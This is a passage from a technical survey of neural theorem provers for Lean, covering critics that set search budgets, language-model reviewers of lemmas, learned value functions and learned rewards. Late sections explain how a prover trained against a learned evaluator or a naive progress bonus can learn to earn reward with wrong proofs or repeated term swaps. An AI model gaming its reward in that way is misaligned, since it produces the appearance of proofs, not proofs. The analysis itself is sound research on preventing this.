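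A larger model had reportedly solved all of these problems before, so many of the theorems the prover abandoned were provable. This is consistent with the rule, which stops work on a target when the next attempt isn't worth the effort, whether or not the target is true. Some of the abandoned lemmas may well have been false, since a language model wrote them.

AlphaProof's training does nearly the opposite after a failure, giving the statement a longer search next time. The approaches suit different circumstances. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues repeat the same kind of attempt with an unchanged model, so earlier failures are directly relevant to the next one, whereas AlphaProof often has a better network by its next attempt. AlphaProof also has to keep finding harder statements to learn from, while a prover that only needs to finish one theorem can try a different set of lemmas. *LEVER* instead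 includes predicted effort in the values that guide the search itself.

### A language model sets the budget

*VERITAS* uses general language models without further training. Its first phase samples five complete proofs of a theorem. If Lean rejects them all, a second phase searches from the parts that Lean accepted, normally for up to ten expansions with six candidate proofs each. Before this search, a language model acting as the critic reads the statement, the rejected proofs and Lean's error messages, and estimates the probability that the search will succeed. If the estimate is below 0.1, the theorem gets two expansions instead of ten.

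The test used miniF2F's 244 test theorems and two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The critic rated the theorems that remained after the first phase and some automatic repairs.

| Critic's estimate | Expansions allowed | Solved with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Solved with GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 10 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
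| 0.6 or more | 10 | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The estimates clearly separate the theorems, but the first row overstates the separation because its theorems had only a fifth of the budget. The smaller budget probably matters less than this ratio suggests, because about 70% of the proofs found in the second phase came before or during the first expansion. Two other methods spent their full budgets on the low-rated theorems and solved at most two of them with either model. Both were weaker provers overall, so their failures do not show what VERITAS would have achieved with ten expansions.

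A more direct test is to remove the critic. With Claude Haiku 5.5, this made the search phase cost 41% more and solve one more theorem, a difference within the variation between repeated runs of the full system, which solved 212 to 214. With GPT-6 Luna, the search phase cost 26% more and solved five more theorems. The full system solved 202 to 204 in three runs with that model, while the version without the critic solved 207, which suggests that the critic did prevent some proofs. If all five extra theorems were among those rated below 0.1, the success rate in that group would have been 6 of 29 instead of 1 of 29. But the critic also ranked partial proofs, and some of the difference may come from removing that ranking.

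The extra search with GPT-6 Luna cost 36 cents, or about seven cents per additional theorem, compared with an average of two to three cents per proof in the second phase. Still, few users would give up five theorems to save 36 cents. The trade-off looks different for the systems that Rögnvaldsson and colleagues mention, which cost $40 to $50 per problem.

The critic also judges whether each theorem is false as stated, taking into account details such as how Lean subtracts natural numbers. It marked nine theorems as false with one model and 12 with the other, but VERITAS then proved one of them. A disproof that the kernel accepts cannot be wrong in this way. VERITAS doesn't attempt disproofs, so the other 20 judgements remain unchecked, and those theorems would be natural ones to try to disprove.

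### How a low estimate makes itself true

When an estimate controls the search budget, it also affects the outcome later used to judge it. If the estimate is too high, the goal gets a long search and still fails, which is evidence that the estimate was wrong. But a goal whose estimate is too low often fails because its search was short, and that failure appears to confirm the estimate.

VERITAS's two budgets show how this could become permanent if a critic trained on the outcomes. Suppose each expansion has an independent 5% chance of proving any goal of a certain kind. Two expansions then succeed with probability

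1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

and ten succeed with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the critic first rates these goals at 0.05, they all get two expansions, and 9.75% of the searches succeed. A critic that fits this record perfectly raises its estimate to 0.0975. This is still below the threshold of 0.1, so the goals continue to get two expansions and the estimate never changes again. If the critic had started at 0.2 instead, the goals would have had ten expansions, and the estimate would have risen to 0.4 and stayed there.

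Both final estimates match the success rates the prover observes, so comparing estimates with outcomes would not reveal the problem. Under the same assumptions, the problem can affect any goal that the full search has between a 10% and a 41% chance of proving. The prover proves easier goals often enough in two expansions for their estimates to rise above the threshold, and estimates for harder goals would stay below it even with the full budget.

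VERITAS cannot get stuck in this way, because its critic does not learn from the outcomes. However, *VERITAS* suggests training a critic on the system's search logs as future work, and those logs include the shortened searches. The system also drops any partial proof that its critic rates below 0.05. It never expands these partial proofs, so the logs contain no outcomes that could contradict their ratings.

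The effect also occurs within a single search. If GPT-f ran out of budget before reaching a low-rated goal, it labelled the goal N. Training on that label lowered the ratings of similar goals, so searches in the next round reached them later. The human proofs in the training data prevented this only for the goals they contained.

One remedy is to give a random sample of low-rated goals the full budget. If one in ten gets it, training can use only those searches and count each ten times, so that low-rated goals keep their proper weight relative to the rest. In the example, the critic would train on a 40% success rate, which would raise its estimate. This adds only modest computation because most low-rated goals still get the short search. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting their training data with a fixed limit on attempts, before they apply their rule. A critic could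 also take the budget as an input, so that a failure after two expansions would count as evidence only about searches of that length.

AlphaProof's matchmaker partly guards against neglecting provable statements that are still undecided. Its listed settings depend on the results of past attempts and include no critic's estimate, and an undecided statement keeps a positive sampling weight while its budget grows. A provable statement can still wait a long time because it is sampled a tenth as often as an interesting one, half of its attempts go to the negation, and it may need many failures before a search is long enough to find the proof.

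## Language models as judges of unproved subgoals

The prover of Rögnvaldsson and colleagues gives up on a set of lemmas only after at least two failed attempts to prove one of them. Some newer provers try to reject bad lemmas before attempting them. They ask a general language model whether the lemmas are worth the effort, which the proof assistant cannot check.

### What a valid outline guarantees

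These provers often start by writing an outline, a Lean proof of the theorem that relies on lemmas they have stated but not proved. Lean accepts the keyword `sorry` in place of a missing proof. If `sorry` appears only in the lemmas, Lean has confirmed that the lemmas together imply the theorem, so proving all of them completes the proof.

The check does not cover the lemmas. A model could state 0 = 1 as a lemma, and Lean would derive any theorem from it. It could also restate the theorem under another name and derive the original in one line. Tactics can also leave bad subgoals, such as n + k ≤ n in the first section, but most tactics compute their subgoals from the goal. A language model can write any statement as a lemma.

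Since the lemmas of a valid outline imply the theorem,

Pr(every lemma is provable) ≤ Pr(the theorem is provable)

An outline helps because short proofs are easier to find than long ones and the prover keeps each lemma it proves, but it can't make a proof more likely to exist. In the simple model with a 0.8 chance of success per step, a 20-step proof takes about 87 tries on average. If an outline splits the same proof into four lemmas of five steps, each lemma takes about three tries, so the whole proof takes about 12 much shorter tries. All that work is wasted if one of the four lemmas is false.

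A tree search over tactics can work despite some bad subgoals because it makes hundreds or thousands of passes that each use little compute. A prover that works from outlines takes far fewer steps, and each uses more compute. One more call to a language model uses little compute compared with trying to prove several bad lemmas.

### LEAP's reviewer

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that uses only general language models, with no extra training on Lean. The prover keeps its work in a graph where the OR nodes are goals and the AND nodes are alternative outlines for proving them. Outlines in different parts of the graph can share a lemma, so LEAP needs to prove it only once.

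LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly. The model writes an argument in ordinary mathematical language, translates it into Lean, and revises it using Lean's error messages. If that fails, the model drafts an informal plan with new lemmas and turns the plan into a Lean outline. LEAP then checks the outline in Lean, has a language model review the lemmas, and confirms that the new links do not create a cycle in the graph, such as two lemmas that rely on each other. If the outline passes, LEAP adds it to the graph and starts on its lemmas.

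The reviewer judges whether the lemmas are relevant to the goal, whether they make the problem easier, and whether they offer a plausible route to a complete proof. If the reviewer rejects the outline, LEAP backtracks to look for another strategy. Suppose one outline in ten would lead to a proof, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the good outlines and 30% of the bad ones. LEAP would then work on three bad outlines for every good one, instead of nine. It would also reject a tenth of the good outlines, which matters most when a goal has only one workable approach.

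With Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in at most two runs per problem. On Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad problems formalized in Lean by Kung and colleagues, it solved 25 of the 30 easier problems and 17 of the 30 harder ones. When the same model wrote whole proofs in one go, it solved six of the easier problems and one of the harder ones, even with 128 attempts per problem. These results are for the whole system. When Kung and colleagues removed the sharing of lemmas and kept the rest of the workflow, LEAP solved 22 easier problems and 12 harder ones. This comparison measures how much the graph contributes, but not how much the reviewer does.

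The reviewer was tested on a single problem, A5 from the 2025 Putnam, which was one of the hardest in the evaluation. With the reviewer, LEAP needed two runs and 122 minutes to solve it. Without the reviewer, LEAP failed in all eight runs. If the reviewer had made no difference, the one success in ten runs would still have fallen among the two reviewed runs one time in five, so the numbers alone are weak evidence that the reviewer helped.

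The record of a failed run is more informative because it shows how the search went wrong. The goal was to prove that two sets of permutations have the same size. LEAP wrote an outline that replaced the names of the sets with their definitions, leaving a lemma about the expanded expressions to prove. Its outline for that lemma put the names back, which required a new lemma identical to the original goal. Lean accepted both outlines because each correctly derived its goal from its lemma. LEAP treated the copy as a new goal and repeated the same two steps until it ran out of budget. The check for circular links evidently missed the repetition, probably because the copy had a different name.

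A program that compared each new lemma with the goals above it would have found this exact copy without a language model. A reviewer is more useful for lemmas that restate the goal in different terms, or that are true but harder to prove than the goal, and the experiment does not show how well it recognises those. LEAP also wastes an unusual amount of effort on bad outlines because it searches depth-first, working below an outline until it succeeds or gives up. A search that spreads its visits, like HyperTree Proof Search, would lose less effort to one endless branch.

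### Judging a plan before any Lean code

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, have a model judge the plan earlier, before the prover has written any Lean. Their system is mainly a search engine for Lean's mathematical library. It starts from library entries that resemble a query and follows the links from each entry to the definitions and theorems it uses. In Reasoning Mode, one of the system's two modes, a language model also plans the proof before the first attempt.

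The model splits the proof into three to seven steps and writes search queries for each. The search engine returns up to 50 library entries per query, and another call to the model filters out the irrelevant ones. A judge then reads the theorem, the plan and the remaining entries, and labels the plan good or bad. Xu and colleagues adapted the judge's instructions from LeanSearch v2, an earlier search system.

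The instructions define difficulty in terms of Lean rather than mathematics. The judge assesses whether each step has a clear conclusion that could become a Lean subgoal, whether it is mathematically sound, and how much Lean code it would need. One warning sign is a hidden conversion between kinds of number, which a mathematician would hardly notice but which can take several extra lines in Lean. If the theorem a step needs is missing from the retrieved library entries, the judge must count the step as unsupported, even if the model can produce one from memory. This rule protects against invented library theorems, but it also penalises good plans when the search engine misses a relevant theorem.

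If the judge labels a plan bad, it gives reasons and suggestions, and the model writes a completely new plan. Two lines of planning run in parallel, each with a first plan and up to three revisions, and the first plan labelled good goes to the prover. If the judge rejects all eight plans, the system pools the library entries from the last plan of each line and the prover starts anyway. A rejection therefore only delays the attempt and changes the advice the prover gets. The instructions refer to a later stage that would fill in an outline, but in these experiments the prover writes a complete proof and revises it when Lean reports errors.

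Xu and colleagues did not test the system with only the judge removed. The nearest comparison is between Reasoning Mode and Standard Mode. In Standard Mode, the prover starts without a plan and searches the library only after a failed attempt. They ran both modes with two search engines on 210 problems, with and without a "failure memory" that warns the prover about errors it keeps repeating. The table shows the total number of problems solved within 32 attempts across their benchmarks.

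| Search engine | Failure memory | Standard Mode | Reasoning Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanSearch v2 | Off | 136 | 145 |
| LeanSearch v2 | On | 134 | 142 |
| Lean Graph Search | Off | 143 | 143 |
| Lean Graph Search | On | 142 | 151 |

Reasoning Mode solved eight or nine more problems in three of the comparisons and no more in the fourth. With Lean Graph Search, it also cost between a fifth and a half more in model calls, depending on the benchmark. The gains could come from the plan, the earlier library search, the filter or the judge. Running Reasoning Mode but always accepting the first plan would separate the judge's effect from the others.

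### A value function trained on comparisons

Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, train their judge instead of prompting it, and it scores complete proof attempts that Lean has rejected rather than subgoals. They arrange the attempts in a tree with the problem at the root. When the root is expanded, the prover writes a new proof from scratch. When any other node is expanded, the prover revises the failed proof there using Lean's error messages.

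The search uses a value function to choose which node to expand. The value function is a copy of the prover with an added output that gives each node a single number, V. It is trained on pairs of nodes from earlier searches, with one node in each pair marked as better. On a path that ended in a proof, a later attempt counts as better than an earlier one. The root counts as better than any attempt that is not on a successful path, because starting over would have been better than a repair that did not lead to a proof.

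Li and colleagues do not print their loss, but they cite the standard method for learning from preferences, by Christiano and colleagues. In its usual form, the loss for a pair in which s is better than s′ is

−log σ(V(s) − V(s′)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is 0.13 if the better node scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training raises the better node's score relative to the other's.

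During a search, the probability of expanding a node is proportional to e raised to its score:

π(s) ∝ exp(V(s))

For example, if the root scores 1 and two failed attempts score 0 and 2, the search chooses them with probabilities of 24%, 9% and 67%. Adding five points to all three scores would change neither these probabilities nor the loss. Because only the differences between scores matter, a prover can use them to rank the nodes of a tree but not to tell whether every node is hopeless, so it could not use them to decide when to abandon a theorem.

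The difference in value between a failed attempt and the root does carry some information about success. Suppose 10% of attempts of a certain kind lie on a successful path. If we ignore comparisons between two attempts on the same path, a perfectly fitted value function sets σ(V(attempt) − V(root)) to 0.1, and the search expands such an attempt one ninth as often as the root. The 10% figure has the same weakness as GPT-f's labels, because an attempt counts as a loss even if the prover could have repaired it with a few more tries.

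The first value function learns from random tree search, which expands every node with equal probability. Each later version learns from searches guided by the one before it. Every node keeps some chance of expansion, so the search can occasionally repair a low-rated attempt. That attempt then lies on a successful path, and the next round of training ranks it above the root. But this correction can be slow, because the search expands a node rated five points below the root only 0.7% as often as the root.

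Li and colleagues compared guided and random search using two provers they had already trained to repair failed proofs, Kimina (8 billion parameters) and Goedel (32 billion).

| Benchmark, attempts per problem | Kimina, random | Kimina, guided | Goedel, random | Goedel, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test (244 problems), 64 | 198 | 200 | 206 | 212 |
| ProofNet (371), 64 | 58 | 57 | 88 | 90 |
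| MathOlympiadBench (360), 64 | 31 | 31 | 109 | 124 |
| PutnamBench (660), 64 | 17 | 20 | 63 | 63 |
| PutnamBench (660), 256 | 21 | 25 | 104 | 110 |

Guided search's largest gain over random search is 15 problems, for Goedel on MathOlympiadBench. Most of the other differences are small enough to be chance, though more of them favour guided search than random search. Training the model to repair proofs helped much more than training a value function to choose which proof to repair. On PutnamBench with 64 attempts, the original Goedel model solved 32 problems by writing independent proofs, and the retrained one solved 63 with random search. The value function accounts for less than 0.1% of total running time.

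In one example from PutnamBench, random search found a proof after 45 nodes and guided search after five. The value function had scored the root higher than the failed attempts directly below it, so guided search mostly started again from the root. Random search rarely does this once the tree has grown, because the root is then one node among many. In 64 attempts, it expands the root about five times on average.

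### What the judges learn from

The critics in earlier sections, and the value function of Li and colleagues, learn from what their own provers managed to prove. A prompted judge relies instead on its general training and its instructions, so it may rate a lemma as easy because it is presented that way in textbooks, even if the prover always fails on such lemmas. But the judge is not trained on the false zeros in a search record, and it can be useful on the first problem, before any searches have produced training data.

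| Judge | Learns from the prover's searches | Output | Later proofs change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's reviewer | No | Accept or reject | No |
| Judge in Lean Graph Search | No | Good or bad, with reasons | No |
| Value function of Li and colleagues | Yes, from pairs of attempts | A score relative to other attempts | Yes, at the next round of training |

None of these outputs is a probability that a goal has a proof. VERITAS's prompted critic estimates a probability but, like the others, does not learn from the results of its searches. A yes-or-no verdict is also harder to use than a score. With only a verdict, LEAP cannot put more effort into a promising outline than into a barely acceptable one, and Kung and colleagues suggest ranking outlines as future work.

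Researchers could still compare a prompted judge's verdicts with later proofs. LEAP's graph records which accepted outlines led to proofs, so it could show how often the reviewer wrongly accepted an outline. To measure how often the reviewer wrongly rejected one, LEAP would have to attempt a random sample of the rejected outlines.

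## When an estimate becomes the reward for training the prover

LEAP's reviewer can waste computation or block a good outline, but its verdicts never change the model that writes the outlines. Most neural provers retrain their policies, and an estimate can affect that training in three ways. If the policy trains only on verified proofs, the estimate affects only which proofs the search finds. If the policy learns to imitate the search's choices, including those at goals it never proved, the estimate shapes the training targets. If the estimate is itself the reward, training makes the policy produce more of whatever the estimate rates highly.

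Training on verified proofs is the safest of these, because every example the policy gets is correct even if the estimate is wrong. Ousherovitch and Tewari keep this property while giving some steps of a proof more weight than others. In the simplest version of their method, a search with a budget of N tactics spends an equal share, K = N/L, on each step of an L-step proof. If the policy proposes the correct tactic for a step with probability p, that step gets the weight

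w = K · p · (1 − p)^(K − 1) / (1 − (1 − p)^K)

With K = 10, a tactic that the policy proposes half the time gets a weight of about 0.01, because the search will almost certainly find it anyway. A tactic with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.96. If the assumption about how the search uses its budget is wrong, the policy still trains on a valid proof but focuses on steps that need less practice.

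### Imitating the search or its proofs

AlphaZero trains its policy to imitate the search, so the policy assigns more probability to moves that the search visited often. The same method would let a prover learn from searches that found no proof. In the earlier example of two tactics with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the critic scored the second higher, and the first got only 28 of 100 visits. Training the policy on those visits would lower the first tactic's probability from 0.9 to about 0.28, even though the search had proved nothing. This change improves the policy only if the critic is right.

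Lample and colleagues compared this method with training on finished proofs. In the version modelled on AlphaZero, the policy learned the search's weighting of tactics at every goal with enough visits, proved or not. The other versions trained only on tactics from proofs, either of the starting theorem or of any goal solved along the way. Each used either all the proofs in the search record or only those with the fewest steps.

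| Training data for the policy | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search preferences at all well-visited goals | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the starting theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Minimal proofs of the starting theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of all solved goals | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| Minimal proofs of all solved goals | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

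The Metamath figures are for eight attempts per theorem, and the Equations figures count identities proved at least once during training. Imitating the search came last or joint last in every column. Before any training on its own searches, the policy proved 61.0% of the Metamath validation theorems and 55.8% of the test theorems, more than it proved after being trained to imitate the search.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unresolved goals on the poor result from imitating the search. Training on all proofs of the starting theorem uses no unresolved goals, yet it did no better than imitation on Equations and only 0.4 points better on the Metamath test set. Switching from all proofs to minimal proofs made a much larger difference on Equations, raising the result from 60 identities to 114. Imitating the search also teaches the prover the search's detours at goals it did prove,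 so detours probably explain some of imitation's poor result too. Lample and colleagues did not run a cleaner experiment, which would train on minimal proofs wherever they exist and add the search's preferences only at unresolved goals.

The gaps are also much smaller on the test theorems, which were not used in training. The best and worst methods differ by 4.4 points there, compared with 17 on the validation theorems, which the prover attempted repeatedly during training.

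There is still reason to expect imitation to work less well for proofs than for games. A game of Go ends with a winner, so AlphaZero's critic trains on a real result for every position in its training data. A proof search leaves most of its goals neither proved nor disproved, and the steps it favors for those goals depend on the policy's own prior and the critic's estimates. If those estimates are uninformative, the policy mostly learns to reproduce its prior.

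Another way to learn from a failed search is to train on the proofs of any subgoals it solved, since each of those proofs is correct. On Equations, including them raised the number of identities proved from 114 to 125 when the policy trained on minimal proofs. On Metamath, it lowered the validation result by 3.6 points and raised the test result by 1.4, so the benefit is not consistent. The policy also learns nothing from these proofs about the goals that remained open.

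### Predicting Lean's verdict on a finished proof

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) used a learned estimate directly as a reward. Its networks take a complete proof written by a prover and predict whether Lean will accept it. The purpose was to speed up training, because checking a batch of 1,024 proofs with 64 parallel copies of Lean took about 420 seconds, or 40% of each training step, and left the GPUs mostly idle.

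The prover trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs no critic. For each problem, the prover writes a group of attempts, here eight, and each attempt gets a reward r. Its advantage is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. If two of the eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the rest have an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the prover learns nothing from the problem.

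Milikic and colleagues trained their networks to predict the rewards using 4.84 million Lean programs that Lean had checked, of which 44.8% were valid. Their main evaluator has two stages. First, an 8-billion-parameter network reads the proof and outputs a probability that it is valid, and the evaluator rejects any proof below 0.5. A 4-billion-parameter network then copies each remaining proof line by line, inserting the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The evaluator accepts a proof only if the copy reaches the end without a predicted error.

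On 68,932 proofs from three public provers, the evaluator agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time. Rejecting every proof would have scored 59.2%, the share that were invalid. The first stage alone scored 75.2% and the second alone 85.1%. One H100 GPU evaluated 3.5 proofs per second, about four times the rate of 64 copies of Lean combined.

During training, Lean and the evaluator work on the same batch at the same time. The evaluator finishes after about 90 seconds on eight GPUs, by which time Lean has returned verdicts on about 43% of the proofs. The system keeps those verdicts, cancels the remaining checks, and uses the evaluator's predictions for the rest. Proofs that contain a forbidden shortcut, such as `sorry`, get no credit whatever the evaluator predicts. Writing proofs and updating the prover takes another 630 seconds, so a full step takes about 720 seconds instead of 1,050, a 31% reduction.

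Giving Lean only 13 seconds per proof instead of 60 is a simpler method that also cuts scoring to about 90 seconds. Milikic and colleagues trained the same prover both ways and trained another version on predictions alone. They tested each version on the 488 problems of miniF2F, using Lean to check the final proofs.

| Source of the rewards | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 32 attempts | Seconds per step |
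|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 53.8% | 72.8% | |
| Lean, 60-second timeout | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 |
| Lean and predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 |
| Lean, 13-second timeout | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 |
| Predictions only | 59.0% | 70.7% | Not reported |

Mixing in predictions lowered the single-attempt score by only 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between repeated tests of the same prover. The shorter timeout lowered it by 2.6 points, probably because a correct proof that takes Lean 20 seconds to check then gets no reward, so training discourages it. The version without Lean scored even lower on single attempts, which suggests that the completed checks are worth keeping even when they cover less than half of the batch.

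With 32 attempts, every trained version solved slightly fewer problems than the starting prover. This is common in GRPO, which tends to make a prover more reliable on problems it can already solve. The drop was smallest with mixed rewards, but their 1.1-point lead over ordinary Lean rewards is based on one training run with ordinary rewards and two with mixed ones. The second mixed run solved 72.1%.

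Training the evaluator's two networks and a third, smaller one took about 740 GPU-hours. Each prover trained with mixed rewards saves about 130 GPU-hours, so the method breaks even after roughly six runs. It would help less in a laboratory with more processors for Lean. Milikic and colleagues had fairly few, although running 96 copies of Lean on their machine instead of 64 made it less than 1% faster.

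These predictions replace verdicts that are slow but obtainable. In a sample of 24,576 proofs from training, 870 reached the 60-second timeout. When Milikic and colleagues gave those proofs ten minutes each, Lean settled 797 and accepted 463 (58.1% of those settled). Ordinary training had therefore withheld the reward from these correct proofs, 80.1% of which the evaluator would have accepted.

The prediction is also easier to learn than provability. A critic's training data contains few goals known to be unprovable, as we saw with GPT-f's N labels. This evaluator had millions of reliable examples of both accepted and rejected proofs, because a proof that the checker rejects has definitely failed by the checker's rules. Anyone who doubts one of its predictions can run Lean for longer, but when an open goal has no proof to check, waiting longer may never produce an answer. The success of mixed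 rewards is therefore only indirect evidence that a provability estimate could serve as a reward.

### When few candidates are correct

An evaluator that is right 87.8% of the time can still be wrong about most of the proofs it accepts. If a share π of the candidates is correct, and the evaluator accepts a share t of the correct ones and f of the incorrect ones, then the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

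π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f)

Suppose that 5% of candidate proofs are correct and that the evaluator misjudges 12.2% of the correct proofs and 12.2% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts about 44 of the 50 correct proofs and 116 of the 950 incorrect ones, so about 27% of the accepted proofs are correct. To raise this to 90%, the evaluator would have to accept only about one in 200 incorrect proofs.

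The actual error rates are less balanced than in this example. On the benchmark, the evaluator accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs, and its overall accuracy implies that it also accepted about 19% of the invalid ones. At those rates, if 5% of the candidate proofs were correct, only 21% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

Milikic and colleagues worked under much better conditions. They had filtered the training problems by how often a prover could solve them, and in the sample from training, 63.9% of the candidates with a Lean verdict were valid. The evaluator accepted 85.1% of the valid candidates and 11.6% of the invalid ones, so about 93% of the proofs it accepted were valid. The share of valid candidates can be much lower on harder problems. In their benchmark, it was 61.7% for miniF2F problems but only 9.0% for ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics.

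GRPO makes false acceptances especially harmful on hard problems. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, Lean's verdicts would give each a reward of 0, and the policy would not change. But if the evaluator wrongly accepts one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, higher than the 1.73 for each correct proof in the earlier example. With an error rate of 12.2% and independent errors, the evaluator would accept at least one of the eight 65% of the time. On problems the prover never solves, the training signal from a learned reward therefore comes entirely from the evaluator's mistakes, and the prover may learn to write more wrong proofs that the evaluator accepts.

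The same arithmetic applies to a critic that rewards unproved goals. Substitute verdicts are most needed for goals that the search rarely proves. If few of these goals are provable, even a fairly accurate critic will mostly reward unprovable ones.

### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

A critic's estimate can also supplement the reward for a finished proof. A proof of 50 steps may earn a single reward at the end, which gives the policy little information about which steps were useful. A bonus for each tactic that leads to a promising goal gives feedback sooner, but a policy can earn such bonuses without proving anything. For example, suppose the critic rates a goal containing a + b at 0.8, and a tactic that swaps the two terms leads to another goal rated 0.8. If the bonus equals the rating, the policy can earn 16 by swapping the terms 20 times, while a proof earns 1.

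Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add intermediate rewards without this problem. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. In theorem proving, the state would be the whole partial proof with all its open goals, and the potential could be the critic's estimate that the prover will complete it. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

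F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, at most 1. The policy earns a reward for moving to a better state and pays it back when it moves to a worse one. With γ = 1, swapping a + b and b + a earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 every time.

The total over a whole attempt shows why this preserves the best policy. An attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T earns the discounted sum

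(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Attempts at the same theorem share the starting state s₀. If the final state always has a potential of zero, every attempt earns the same extra amount, −Φ(s₀), whatever it did in between. Adding the same number to every policy's result can't change which policy is best.

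The critic can even be badly wrong. Suppose it rates a theorem at 0.5, and the policy can choose between two tactics. One leaves a false subgoal that the critic rates at 0.9. The other leaves a true subgoal that the critic rates at 0.2, but that the prover goes on to prove half of the time. A finished proof earns a reward of 1, and γ is 1.

| Reward | Average total with the false subgoal | Average total with the true subgoal |
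|---|---|---|
| Finished proofs only | 0 | 0.5 |
| With a bonus equal to the new subgoal's estimate | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| With potential-based shaping | −0.5 | 0 |

The direct bonus makes the false subgoal the better choice. Shaping gives the policy 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for reaching the false subgoal, then subtracts 0.9 when the attempt ends. With shaping, the true subgoal stays ahead by 0.5, the same margin as without any extra reward.

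The theorem also has a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, for any extra reward without this form, there is an environment where every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it. A direct bonus may therefore be harmless in a particular prover, but this isn't guaranteed.

The requirement that final states have zero potential is important for unresolved goals. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that it covers every way an attempt can end. In a prover, that includes running out of budget with a goal still open. If the attempt on the false subgoal kept its potential of 0.9 at that point, it would finish with 0.4 instead of −0.5, while the true subgoal would average only 0.1, with a potential of zero for finished proofs and 0.2 for failures. Shaping is safe because it removes all the credit for promising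 goals when no proof follows. It can help a policy learn which steps lead to proofs, but it cannot reward a search for leaving a plausible goal unproved.

The same paper notes that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a prover could use a critic that is still learning. But the guarantee concerns only which policy is best, not how fast training finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by directing exploration away from useful states. On a hard theorem, a policy that keeps trying the false subgoal may never find the proof that would correct it.

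Shaping rewards also have to be assigned to individual steps. GRPO in its usual form gives each whole attempt one reward and subtracts the group's average. All the attempts in a group start from the same theorem, so with γ = 1 each attempt's shaping rewards add up to the same total. Subtracting the average removes that total, so the critic would have no effect.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give separate rewards to individual tactics, using Lean instead of a critic. In a valid proof, every tactic earns 1. In a failed one, the tactics before Lean's first error earn −0.05, and the rest earn −0.1. Kim and Yun describe this as a rough version of reward shaping in which the potential is the chance of completing the proof from its current prefix. They explicitly don't claim the shaping theorem's guarantee, which requires one fixed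 starting potential, because their construction gives each attempt a different one. They score each tactic by its own reward alone because adding the rewards of later tactics made training less stable.

With a 7-billion-parameter prover and 32 attempts per problem, the extra rewards raised the share of miniF2F problems solved from 55.7% under ordinary GRPO to 57.1%. On ProofNet, the share rose from 17.4% to 18.6% with 32 attempts but stayed at 19.0% with 64. These gains are small, and some are within the variation between tests.

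Lean reliably checks whether a tactic is valid, but not whether it helps. In one failed attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, the prover substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation and then called a tactic for linear arithmetic, which could not handle the goal. Only that last tactic got the larger penalty, although the substitutions had made no real progress. Telling useful steps from merely valid ones would require an estimate of provability, which could be wrong.

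### Rewarding outlines with unproved lemmas

Some provers already use a model's judgement of unproved statements as a reward. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) describes a Lean prover with three parts. One model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, a second turns it into a Lean outline with unproved lemmas, and a third tries to prove the lemmas. The third model trains on Lean's verdicts alone, with a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise. Its training set excludes statements that its initial version could not prove at all.

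The outline model cannot train in the same way without waiting for proofs of all its lemmas. Lean checks only that the outline is valid, and language models judge the rest. First, the model that writes ordinary proofs examines each lemma. If it finds any lemma false, the whole outline gets a quality score of −1. Otherwise another call to a language model scores the outline on how well it follows the written proof, how finely it divides the problem, and whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. The reward is then

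R = 1 if there are at least 3 lemmas, Lean accepts the outline and the quality score is at least 0.7; otherwise R = −1

When checking a lemma, the model must judge it as an independent statement, ignore the outline's other lemmas because they may be false, and actively look for a counterexample. It must also account for Lean's conventions. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, and an infinite sum that does not converge equals 0. A lemma that is true in ordinary mathematics but fails under these conventions counts as incorrect. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the model checks lemmas in ordinary language because refuting a lemma this way takes fewer resources than refuting it with a theorem prover.

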